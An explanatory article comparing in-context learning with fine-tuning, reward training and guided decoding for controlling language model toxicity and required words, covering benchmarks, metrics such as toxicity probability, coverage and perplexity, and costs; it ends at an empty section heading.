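# In-context learning versus fine-tuning for controlling language model outputs

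## Toxicity, word constraints and how control is measured

In-context learning and fine-tuning are two ways to control the text a large language model produces. With in-context learning, a user puts instructions or worked examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. With fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on chosen examples or rewards so that it produces the wanted kind of text by default. Researchers have tested both on many tasks, and two of the most common are avoiding abusive text and including or excluding particular words. These tasks are useful to consider together because abusiveness varies by degree, while a word is either present or absent.

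### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each word that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and computes new probabilities. If it draws "all", the most likely next word is "the", with a probability of 0.77. Because the draws are random, the same opening can lead to a different text each time.

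The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are one token each, but the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers is 27 tokens.

The model's parameters, a large collection of numbers mostly called weights, determine the probabilities. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Pretraining, the first round of training, sets the weights by having the model predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which can only continue the text it receives. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests paired with suitable responses, so it tends to answer a request, whereas a base model might simply write more text like it.

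The prompt is the text that the user supplies. It may contain only an instruction (zero-shot prompting) or an instruction with a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). Jurafsky and Martin point out that in both cases the model's weights do not change, only the context and the network's resulting activations. They call this in-context learning because the examples can improve the model's performance much as training would.

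Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), writes the new parameters as Θ + ΔΘ, where Θ is the original parameters and ΔΘ is determined by training on a smaller, specific dataset. An adapter, which takes less compute to train, is a small set of trained parameters or a small trained model that alters the large model's output while the large model's weights stay frozen.

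The same survey has a compact way of writing what all these methods are for. An ordinary model gives a text x₁, …, xₙ the probability

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Controlled generation adds a condition C, such as "polite" or "contains the word solar", to every factor:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | C) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, C).

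In-context learning supplies C as more text to the left of xᵢ. Fine-tuning builds it into the function p.

### Soft attributes and hard constraints

Liang and colleagues distinguish soft control of a text's abstract properties, such as sentiment, style, topic and safety, from hard control of its specific form and vocabulary. Toxicity is a soft attribute because a text can be more or less abusive, and a human reader or a classifier trained on human judgements has to judge how abusive it is. "Include the word solar" is a hard constraint, and a few lines of code can check whether a text meets it. Other hard constraints in *UltraGen* (2025), a paper on combining many such demands, concern the number of paragraphs, the use of capitals and the phrase that opens the response. Hard constraints that require or forbid particular words are called lexical constraints.

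A ban on swear words is a hard constraint, since a program can check the output against a list, but it usually serves a soft goal, such as making text less toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested such a ban on GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI, by setting the probability of every word on a list of profanities and slurs to zero. The model then continued harmless sentence openings 25 times each. At least one continuation was toxic for 43% of the openings with the ban, compared with 48% without it. Text can be insulting without swear words, so even a perfectly enforced ban reduced toxicity only slightly.

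### Measuring toxicity

Gehman and colleagues ran that experiment on their own test bed, also named RealToxicityPrompts, which is now the usual one for this task. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored each with the Perspective API, an online classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The score, between 0 and 1, is the estimated likelihood that a text is toxic, which Jigsaw defines as rude or unreasonable enough to drive others out of a conversation. Toxic sentences are rare online, so the researchers drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all, and cut each in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, is the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic on their own, with scores of 0.5 or more, and about 77,000 are not.

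To test a model, a researcher samples 25 continuations of each prompt, in the original set-up up to 20 tokens long, and has Perspective score them. Two measures come out of this:

- **Average maximum toxicity:** take the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, then average over all prompts.
- **Toxicity probability:** the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

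In 2020, GPT-2 had an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts. GPT-3, with more than a thousand times as many parameters, did no better, at 0.52 and 0.50. On toxic prompts, GPT-2's scores rose to 0.75 and 0.88. These are old base models, and their scores are mainly useful as a baseline for later work.

A toxicity probability of 0.48 means that 48% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25, so the share of all continuations that are toxic can be much lower. If each continuation is toxic with probability 0.02, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the 25 is toxic is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. A model that always produces abuse after 40% of prompts and never after the rest also gets a toxicity probability of 0.40, though 40% of its continuations are toxic rather than 2%. The measure is also not proportional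 to the underlying rate. In the independent case, cutting the rate from 2% to 1% lowers the toxicity probability from 40% to 22%, while increasing the rate to 5% raises it to 72%.

Evaluations count the most toxic of 25 continuations because an application with many users samples from the model many times, and the rare toxic output is the one that does harm. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large language model of that name, notes that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred is likely to be a serious problem for applications. A model with that rate would look almost free of toxicity if its scores were averaged over all continuations.

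All the results here depend on a single classifier, Perspective API, whose scores have drifted. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that a later version labelled 49% fewer of the same prompts as toxic. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

### Measuring required words

The standard test bed for lexical constraints is *CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). The task is to write one plausible sentence about an everyday scene that uses every concept in a given set. For example, a valid sentence for dog, frisbee, catch and throw is "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it". Inflected forms count, so "catches" satisfies "catch". The dataset has 35,141 sets of three to five concepts, which the researchers picked from captions of photographs and videos so that the words plausibly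 belong together. The test portion has 1,497 sets of four or five concepts. No two concepts that appear together in one of these sets appear together in a training set, so a fine-tuned model can't rely on combinations from its training data.

Keyword coverage is the fraction of the required words that appear in the output. The all-constraints success rate is stricter. *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls it the instance success rate and defines it as the average score across outputs, where an output scores 1 if it contains every required word and 0 otherwise. If "park" is added to the four concepts above, the frisbee sentence contains four of the five required words, so its coverage is 80% but it scores 0 for instance success. A model that missed one word in five every time would have 80% coverage and an instance success rate of zero.

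Real systems show gaps between measures that are nearly as wide. Lorandi and Belz (2026) re-ran a dozen published systems under identical conditions in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. On the word task, each text had to contain four keywords, such as router, Linux, keyboard and server. BOLT, a system that steers GPT-2 by adding adjustable biases to its word scores, got at least one keyword into 99% of texts and all four into 27%, with coverage of about 66%. Any of these figures could be reported as the main result, but which one matters depends on the use. A missing word can be acceptable in a story prompt but probably not in a legal notice.

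Even with a hard constraint, someone has to decide what counts as a match. A checker may require the exact word, or first reduce every word to its dictionary form so that "catches" matches "catch". Lorandi and Belz used both methods. For C BART, a model that inserts and replaces words around the required ones, exact matching found every keyword in every text, but coverage after reduction was 98.9%, most likely because the software that reduced the words made mistakes. The effect is small, but comparing figures across papers takes care, partly because they use "coverage" for different measures. *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)* (Lu, Brahman and colleagues, 2023) uses it for an all-or-nothing measure that also requires the words to appear in the order given.

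CommonGen tests inclusion only. For forbidden words the natural measure is the share of outputs in which none of them appears.

### Fluency and diversity

A model can get a perfect score on each of these measures without writing anything useful. A model that answered every prompt with the same pleasantry would have a toxicity probability of zero, and one that printed "dog frisbee catch throw" would have full coverage. Liang and colleagues give a milder example, an on-topic but badly written reply to someone who wants help growing tomatoes: "Tomatoes need sun water good grow."

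In practice too, a system can use more of the required words but write much worse sentences. ConstLeven, one of the systems Lin and colleagues tested, builds its sentences around the required words without any pretraining on general text. It reached 94.5% coverage, against 79.1% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 99.3% for people. But when five graduate students ranked the sentences of six systems by plausibility, ConstLeven came first for 3.2% of concept sets and GPT-2 for 21.5%.

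Panels of readers are slow and expensive, so most papers measure fluency by perplexity, which shows how improbable a text is in the eyes of a second language model. For a text S of |S| tokens,

PPL(S) = exp(−(1/|S|) · ln p(S)),

and lower is better. Take the two tokens "all the" from the earlier example, with probabilities 0.44 and 0.77. Their product is 0.339, and the formula gives a perplexity of about 1.7. Two tokens with probabilities 0.08 and 0.05 would come to 15.8. One can think of the number as the count of equally likely options that the model was, on average, choosing among.

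Lu and colleagues list results for GeDi, a method that uses a second, fine-tuned model to steer GPT-2 away from toxic words. GeDi cut the toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.217 but raised perplexity from 11.3 to 60.0, so the toxicity figure alone overstates its success.

Perplexity is still a rough measure. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found that short texts tend to score worse than long ones, that punctuation can shift the score a lot, and that repetition improves it. Repetition is the most awkward problem. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) explains that after one token has appeared 20 times in a row, a language model assigns a high probability to it appearing again, so gibberish gets an excellent score. Good text can also score badly. Lorandi and Belz measured perplexities in the thousands for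 Falcon 40B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, but a measure that corrects for rare words put its fluency in the normal range. Researchers know about these problems but still report perplexity. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on hiding identifying marks in generated text, includes it "only because it is customary".

Repetition is one reason to measure diversity separately. The usual measure is Distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a body of output divided by the total number of n-word sequences. When Lorandi and Belz had systems write on set topics, CTRL, a model that takes its instructions as special code words, produced fluent but very repetitive text. It had the best perplexity, 17.9, but its Distinct-3 was 8.5%, compared with 89.1% for GeDi.

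Low diversity also distorts the toxicity measures themselves, because they are based on the worst of 25 draws. Suppose a model with a 2% rate of toxic continuations began producing the same continuation 25 times for each prompt. It would then have only one independent draw per prompt, and its toxicity probability would fall from 40% to 2% with no change in how often its output is toxic. Part of the improvement from any training that narrows a model's range can come from this effect, so a drop in measured toxicity is stronger evidence of less toxic output when Distinct-n has held steady.

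The more careful studies also use human raters. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) had three annotators rate each output from 1 to 10 for whether it met the condition and, separately, for fluency, so that a method that met the condition by producing nonsense would get a low fluency score.

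## How prompts and training change a model's next-word probabilities

Every method of controlling a model's output changes its next-token probabilities. A prompt changes the model's input, fine-tuning changes its weights, and guided decoding adjusts the probabilities after the model has computed them. The methods differ in how much they can change the probabilities and in what else changes along with them.

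### Conditioning on a prompt

A prompted model assigns an output y the probability p(y | I, E, x), where I is the instruction, E the examples and x the input. The instruction and examples can change the output a great deal because the same input can have many plausible continuations. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) gives the example of "I didn't enjoy the movie". In pretraining text, this sentence could come before a complaint about the acting, a label such as "This is negative sentiment", or a French translation. A base model given only the sentence spreads its probability over all three, and a prompt can move it onto one.

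Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe this as Bayesian updating. A well-trained model behaves as if it had a probability for each kind of text τ that could have produced the context, and its prediction averages over the kinds:

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | context, τ) · p(τ | context).

One test of this idea used small networks that predict coin flips, for which the ideal answer can be computed exactly. The training sequences came from coins with every possible bias. After h heads and t tails, the ideal predictor for such data gives heads a probability of (h + 1) / (h + t + 2). With no prompt, this is 0.50. If the target is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a prompt of one head and four tails lowers the prediction to 0.29, and ten heads and forty tails lower it to 0.21, without any change to the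 weights. Real language models only approximate such a predictor, so this account is a rough guide to what prompts can do.

Instructions and examples are two kinds of evidence about which text should follow. An instruction names the task in a few tokens, but it works only if training has linked those words to the right behaviour. It also leaves many details unspecified, since "Write politely" fits both a business letter and a greeting card. Examples show the length, format and degree of politeness without naming them, and they also work on base models.

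*Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen, 2022) shows how strongly context in a prompt can change a model's completions. The researchers had GPT-2 complete "I thought the movie was" 100 times. With no added context, 20% of the completions were negative and none contained the word "cat". After a context that primed the model for negative sentiment, 92% were negative. After a list of sentences about cats, 60% contained "cat". With both contexts in the prompt, 65% were negative and 50% contained "cat", so each context partly weakened the other's effect.

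A model's predictions are also sensitive to details of the prompt that a human reader would ignore. The model computes its prediction from the exact sequence of tokens, so two wordings of the same request can give different probabilities. Reordering examples can also change the probabilities, because swapping two examples changes the model's internal representation of everything after them. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of the tokens by using artificial languages, which are sets of strings that follow a made-up grammar, and changing the symbols while keeping the grammar the same. In-context learning in the model Qwen-2.5-7B did worse with symbols that are very rare in pretraining text than with digits or Latin letters, while the results of fine-tuning varied much less.

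Neither prompting nor fine-tuning can completely rule out a forbidden word. A language model's last step, the softmax, exponentiates a raw score for each token and divides by the total, so every token keeps a probability above zero. If a prompt cuts the forbidden word's probability to 0.001 at each step, the chance that it appears at least once in 500 tokens is still 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. Fine-tuning can make such slips rarer, but fine-tuned models have the same last step. This limit matters more for hard constraints, which a single token can break, than for tone, which depends on all 500 tokens together. Some sampling methods discard unlikely tokens, but they select them by probability, not by whether they break the rule.

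### Contrastive conditioning

A more forceful use of prompts is to run the model under two opposite contexts and compare the results. In the method of Wingate and colleagues, the positive context x⁺ is a list of kind and polite sentences, and the negative context x⁻ is a collection of racist, sexist and vulgar ones. For each candidate token xₜ after the text so far, x_h, the comparison gives a score between 0 and 1:

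f(xₜ) = p(xₜ | x⁺, x_h) / [p(xₜ | x⁺, x_h) + p(xₜ | x⁻, x_h)].

The score serves as an estimate of how likely the text is to have the wanted attribute if it continues with xₜ. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the token is proportional to

f(xₜ)^ω · p(xₜ | x_h),

where the second factor is the model's ordinary prediction and the exponent ω sets the strength of control.

For a made-up example, take the opening "My neighbour is an" and assume that only three words can follow.

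| Next word | Ordinary probability | Positive context | Negative context | Score f | Result with ω = 1 | Result with ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| actor | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| idiot | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

"Actor" is equally likely under both contexts, so its score is a neutral 0.5. Relative to a neutral word, a word's probability can rise by at most a factor of 2^ω, since f can't exceed 1, but it can fall almost to zero. The method is therefore better suited to suppressing words than to introducing them. Raising ω can also make harmless words less likely. At ω = 2, "actor" loses probability to "engineer", which fits the polite examples better.

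Wingate and colleagues measured this trade-off on 2,000 of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with four sizes of GPT-2. A higher ω lowered toxicity and raised perplexity, and the effect was weaker in the larger models. The method needs no training, but it runs the model three times for every token. The toxic context alone took up about 900 tokens, most of the 1,024 that GPT-2 can process at once.

The same formula covers hard constraints, such as a list of forbidden words. For such a list, f can be exactly 1 or 0, which isn't possible for toxicity, and a token that breaks the rule gets a probability of zero, as in token masking.

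### Learned prompts and prefixes

A prompt can consist of trained numbers instead of words. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and developers can create a soft prompt by training such numbers directly while keeping the model's weights fixed. Prefix tuning puts trained vectors in front of the input at every layer of the network. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) ranks ordinary prompts lowest in expressive power, trained input embeddings higher and full prefixes highest. In its experiments, performance rose with prefix length up to 200 vectors for summarising and 10 for turning tables into text, then dropped slightly.

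Soft prompts solved the length problem of contrastive conditioning. Wingate and colleagues trained short soft prompts to reproduce the model's predictions after the full contexts. Training each prompt took one to four hours of processor time. In most of their tests, even a single trained vector reduced toxicity at least as well as the 900-token text. They could not fully explain this, but suggested that the smallest prompts keep only the essential attribute. A general quality such as toxicity seems to need very little room in a prompt, while particular words and facts need more. As they shortened the soft prompt for a paragraph about two bakers who like to travel, GPT-2's answers about specific facts got worse faster than its answers about general themes.

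Petrov and colleagues use a counting argument to show what trained vectors add in principle. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V possible one-token prompts but V^V ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token input. If V = 3, the 3 prompts can produce at most 3 of the 27 assignments. A trained vector can take infinitely many values, and Petrov and colleagues construct a network in which a single vector can select any of the assignments. However, they chose that network's weights for this purpose, and they argue that even a full prefix is quite limited for a model whose weights come from pretraining.

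Their argument concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the network design behind these models) moves information between positions in a text. Trained matrices compute a score sᵢⱼ for how relevant position j is to position i, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ).

The output tᵢ is the average of vectors computed from the positions, weighted by Aᵢⱼ. A one-vector prefix adds a position 0 with a score of its own. It leaves the other scores as they were and only enlarges the denominator, so the new weights and output are

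A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ · (1 − A′ᵢ₀) and t′ᵢ = A′ᵢ₀ · v + (1 − A′ᵢ₀) · tᵢ,

where v depends on the prefix alone. Suppose three input words have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix takes half of the attention. The weights become 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, still in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. No prefix can make the third word matter more than the first. It can only mix a fixed vector into the output, in a proportion that depends on the input. Fine-tuning changes the matrices behind the scores and can reorder the weights freely.

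Petrov and colleagues tested whether this matters by training tiny transformers on number puzzles. One learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a trained prefix reached 0%. Another model learned four tasks at once, two kinds of sorting and adding 1 or 2 to each digit, from inputs that didn't indicate which task to do. A prefix raised its accuracy on the chosen task from about 25% to at least 90%. In a deeper model, a prefix could also combine two known skills, sorting and then adding 1, with 93% accuracy. But it reached only 1% on a task that needed a new skill, counting how often each digit occurs. A small weight-based adapter with as many trained parameters as the prefix reached 92% on the counting task, so the prefix didn't fail because it had too few parameters.

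*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* concludes that prompts and prefixes bring out skills that a model already has but may be unable to add new ones. The exact result covers only one attention layer, and the experiments used toy models. In a model with more layers, a prefix also changes the input to the next layer and therefore that layer's attention pattern, though in a more restricted way than fine-tuning can. The result also assumes that the prompt comes before the input. It may not hold for an instruction that a user types after the text, because the model computes its representation of the instruction partly from that text. The paper's original abstract called soft prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but the April 2024 revision changed this to "potentially less expressive".

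Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute the explanation because they found that prefixes in deep models change attention patterns considerably and still perform poorly. They attribute this to competition within the softmax, where the prefix and the input share a fixed total of attention. If every position had the same score, a 10-vector prefix would get 10% of the attention next to 90 input tokens and 1% next to 990. A short prefix therefore loses influence as the text grows, but a longer one leaves less attention for the input. When Wang and colleagues moved the prefix out of the softmax, accuracy with few training examples averaged 29.4 percentage points higher than with ordinary prefix tuning. Their version also contains a more flexible trained matrix, so not all of the gain can count as evidence that competition is the cause.

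Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) find a similar trade-off for ordinary text prompts in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. They define a task as a set of questions with their correct answers. They prove that if a transformer fails at a long task with no prompt, a much shorter prompt will very probably not help, because it has too little influence on the later part of the output. If the prompt is much longer than the task, the model tends to give the same answer to all questions of the same length that end in the same token. They advise keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's. They also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. These theorems are about tasks in general and don't show that a short request for politeness must fail, since pretraining data includes plenty of polite text.

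The theory gives more reason to expect that a prompt can control tone than that it will fail to control words. A pretrained model can already produce polite text, so a prompt only has to select it. But copying a word from earlier in a text is also common in pretraining data, so a request to include "solar" shouldn't need a new attention pattern either. If a model misses required words, the more likely reasons are that the request loses influence over a long output or that the model has to satisfy several demands at once.

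Genewein and colleagues also describe a case that even ideal prompting can't handle, in which the target is a mixture of two equally likely coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. A prompt of flips tends to make the predictor more certain of a single bias, so it can't specify that the bias is one of these two values and nothing in between. Soft prompts also failed, while methods that change the weights could succeed.

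### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of wanted text and adjusts the weights to make that text more probable. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability of each token in the example:

L(θ) = −(1/|y|) · Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

In the earlier example, the model gave "the" a probability of 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". If the training text has "the" there, the loss at that position is −ln 0.33, or 1.11. A training step changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the probability rises to 0.40, the loss falls to 0.92. The same weights produce every prediction, so the step also changes the probabilities after other text, which is how fine-tuning makes a behaviour the default.

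Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) applies this loss to toxicity. A developer continues training the model on text that a classifier rates as non-toxic. This reduces toxicity only partly. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, DAPT lowered toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.360 and raised perplexity from 11.3 to 31.2.

DAPT may leave so much toxicity because its loss function has no term for toxicity. The loss rewards similarity to the training text in every respect, including topic and style, and toxicity falls as a side effect. At each position, training pushes the correct token's score up and every other token's score down in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the training text has "colleague" where the model gave "friend" a probability of 0.30 and an insult 0.01. Training pushes "friend" down thirty times as hard as the insult,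 though only the insult is a problem.

Lu and colleagues mention other drawbacks of fine-tuning. It is hard to collect text that captures exactly the desired quality, and a model can fit the new text too closely and lose general abilities such as learning from examples in its prompt.

### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory and leaves the developer with a complete new copy of the model for each behaviour. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the most common way around this. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

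W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536 trained values, about 0.4% as many as in W. This reduction is possible because BA can only change the layer's output along eight independent directions.

LoRA changes which parameters are trained but leaves the training objective unchanged, so developers can use it with the supervised loss or with a reward. Unlike a prefix, it can alter the matrices that produce attention scores, and it takes up no room in the prompt. After training, a developer can add BA to W once and run the model at its normal speed, or keep the small matrices separate and switch between several behaviours on one copy of the large model.

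### Training on a reward

Reinforcement learning drops the example texts. The model writes its own outputs, a scoring function r gives each a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more probable. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p₀),

where the average is over outputs y from the model in training. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its probabilities have moved from those of the original model p₀, and β sets the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, a model could drift into odd text that happens to score well.

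If training reached the exact optimum, each output would have a probability proportional to

p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

If the original model keeps a rule in 20% of its outputs, and the reward is 1 for keeping it and 0 for breaking it, the optimal model keeps the rule 65% of the time with β = 0.5 and 97% of the time with β = 0.2. The relative probabilities of the outputs that keep the rule don't change. In principle, a reward can therefore change one property without changing the rest of the model's writing, whereas imitation makes all of its writing more like the training text.

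The supervised loss and a reward for following a rule also differ in how heavily they penalize breaking the rule. Suppose a 20-token training sentence contains the required word "solar" once, and the model gives "solar" a probability of 0.5 in its place and each of the other 19 tokens 0.9. Making "solar" certain would lower the average loss by 0.035. Raising the other tokens from 0.90 to 0.94 would lower it by 0.041 but leave the probability of "solar" at 0.5. The supervised loss gives "solar" the same weight as any other token, even though that word decides whether the output is acceptable. A reward for following the rule is 0 if "solar" is missing, however well the rest reads.

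Reward training also lets the model learn from its own mistakes, because the outputs that get a low reward are ones it produced, whereas in supervised training it always continues someone else's correct text. But a reward can only strengthen what the model sometimes does already. If none of the sampled outputs follows the rule, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore often start with supervised examples and switch to rewards later. For hard constraints, the scoring function can be a program that checks the output, which gives a verifiable reward.

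Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard algorithm for this kind of training. It compares each reward with a prediction from an additional trained model, raises the probability of outputs that did better than predicted, and limits how far one update can go. Lu and colleagues point out that such additional models often double the number of parameters to train. Their own algorithm, Quark, stays closer to ordinary fine-tuning and repeats three steps:

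1. Sample outputs from the current model and score them.
2. Sort all outputs so far into five equal groups by score, and put a special token for its group in front of each.
3. Train on the groups with the usual cross-entropy loss and a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Quark uses the supervised loss, but on the model's own outputs, each labeled with a token for its quality. The bad outputs are useful too, because they teach the model what the low-reward tokens mean. After training, the user puts the best group's token in front of the prompt, where it works much like a learned prompt.

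On the test where DAPT had a toxicity probability of 0.360, PPO reached 0.044 and Quark 0.035. Perplexity was 14.3 for PPO and 12.5 for Quark, close to the original model's 11.3. This fits the argument that training with a reward disturbs the rest of the model's writing less, though a larger GPT-2 computed the perplexity, and it assigns lower perplexity to text that resembles GPT-2's own.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) report a smaller gap in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, with 0.130 for PPO and 0.118 for Quark. It probably matters that Lu and colleagues used Perspective scores as both the reward and the test, whereas Li and colleagues tested with Perspective but trained the toxicity classifier for their own reward method on a separate collection of comments. Training on a reward improves whatever the scorer measures, so when the same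 scorer grades the result, the figures can overstate the improvement that a human reader would notice.

A single reward for a whole sentence also doesn't identify the words responsible for it. Li and colleagues instead reward each token based on how much it changes a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text has the wanted attribute. In a sentence that starts politely and ends in an insult, only the insulting words get a low reward. This lowered the toxicity probability modestly, to 0.105. Token-level rewards are less necessary for hard constraints on words, since it is usually obvious which word broke the rule.

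### Decoding with trained scorers

Guided decoding trains a smaller model to adjust the large model's next-word probabilities during generation, without changing the large model's weights. Like contrastive conditioning, it multiplies the large model's probabilities by an estimate of how likely the text is to have the desired attribute, but the estimate comes from training instead of a prompt.

FUDGE uses a classifier that estimates, from an unfinished text, whether the finished text will have attribute c:

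p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, c) ∝ p(c | y₁, …, yᵢ) · p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

DExperts uses two fine-tuned language models, an expert trained on non-toxic text and an anti-expert trained on toxic text. It multiplies the base model's probability for each token by (p_expert / p_anti-expert)^α, where α sets the strength, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This lowers the probability of tokens that are likely only under the anti-expert. If the expert and anti-expert give a token the same probability, only the rescaling affects it.

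Both methods can steer strongly, but they sometimes make the text much less fluent. In a test by Li and colleagues on continuing neutral openings in a positive tone, FUDGE succeeded 96.9% of the time and Quark 95.5%, but FUDGE's perplexity was 266 and Quark's 17. FUDGE's text was probably less fluent because a scorer outside the model can lower the probability of a bad word but can't teach the model a better way to finish the sentence. Policy adapters also use a small helper, but train it with a reward.

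### What each method costs

Setting up a prompt takes only the time to write it, and a user can change it between calls, but the model has to process it again on every call. Training, by contrast, requires most of the work before the first use, as Ghosh and colleagues note.

Whether prompting or fine-tuning is cheaper depends on the number of calls. For example, suppose that fine-tuning costs $500 and replaces a 900-token prompt, and that a million input tokens cost $1. The prompt costs $0.0009 per call, so fine-tuning pays for itself after about 556,000 calls. Storing the model's intermediate results for a repeated prompt would raise this break-even point by making the prompt cheaper. Changing a rule the model should follow would raise it further, because the developer would have to collect data and train again.

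| Method | Cost before use | Cost on every call | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Writing it | Its tokens | Text input |
| Contrastive conditioning | Writing two contexts | Three model runs per token | Next-token probabilities |
| Soft prompt or prefix | A short training run | A few extra positions | The model's internals |
| Supervised fine-tuning or LoRA | Example texts and training | Little or nothing | Weights, or a provider's training service |
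| Reward training | A scorer, many sampled outputs and training | Little or nothing | Weights, or a provider's training service |
| FUDGE or DExperts | Training the scorer or helper models | Extra model runs per token | Next-token probabilities |

Whether people use prompting or fine-tuning often depends on whether they can change the model's weights. People who use a commercial model through a chat window can only write prompts. Wingate and colleagues recommend Quark over their own method when developers can change the weights and don't need to adjust the control from one call to the next, because Quark reduces toxicity further.

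Training can also do less visible damage to a model's other abilities. A prompt leaves the weights intact, so removing it restores the original model. Petrov and colleagues consider the limited power of prompts an advantage, since full fine-tuning can make a model forget earlier skills. They also warn that if prompts mostly bring out skills a model already has, then a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to misbehave suggests that the safety training hid a skill without removing it.

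### How prompting and fine-tuning generalise

Control is only useful if it carries over from the examples to new text. Ghosh and colleagues compared in-context learning and fine-tuning on their artificial languages, using 18 base models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. A string either follows the grammar or breaks it, so the task is more like enforcing a hard constraint than controlling tone. The models received between 1 and 1,024 example strings, either in the prompt or as training data, without any instruction.

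Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a model gave correct strings a higher probability than strings with one error. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct string scores better than a randomly chosen faulty one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning on about 512 examples brought every model above 0.99. In-context learning, which they compared across models with up to 32 examples, averaged 0.59 to 0.78 depending on the model family. Part of that difference comes from the number of examples, but fine-tuning also did better in most models when both methods had the same number. On languages with altered grammars, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked only for the smallest alteration.

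Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that a model generalized better from facts in its prompt than from fine-tuning on them. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and tested whether it could use them in another form, such as "glon are less dangerous than femp". In one test, the model saw sentences that put a fictional celebrity's name before a description, then had to name the celebrity from the description. It was almost always wrong after fine-tuning on these sentences, but almost always right when they were in its prompt. In-context learning also worked better for drawing conclusions from pairs of statements.

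These results are compatible because the studies tested different abilities. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a model had absorbed a pattern from many similar examples, which gradual changes to the weights teach well. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model could reason from a stated fact to a new form of it, which it does better when the fact is in the prompt. Neither study tested control of tone or vocabulary, and Ghosh and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models. By analogy, fine-tuning should suit a fixed rule that applies to many similar texts, such as a house style. A rule that changes with each request, such as a new list of required words, is better stated in the prompt, unless the model is trained on many different stated rules.

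In-context learning can also improve fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues had a model restate, reverse and combine the training facts in its prompt, then added the results to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then matched in-context learning on the celebrity test and beat it on several others. The extra computation happens once, before training, and later calls don't need the facts in the prompt.

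## Small trained add-on models tested on toxicity and required words

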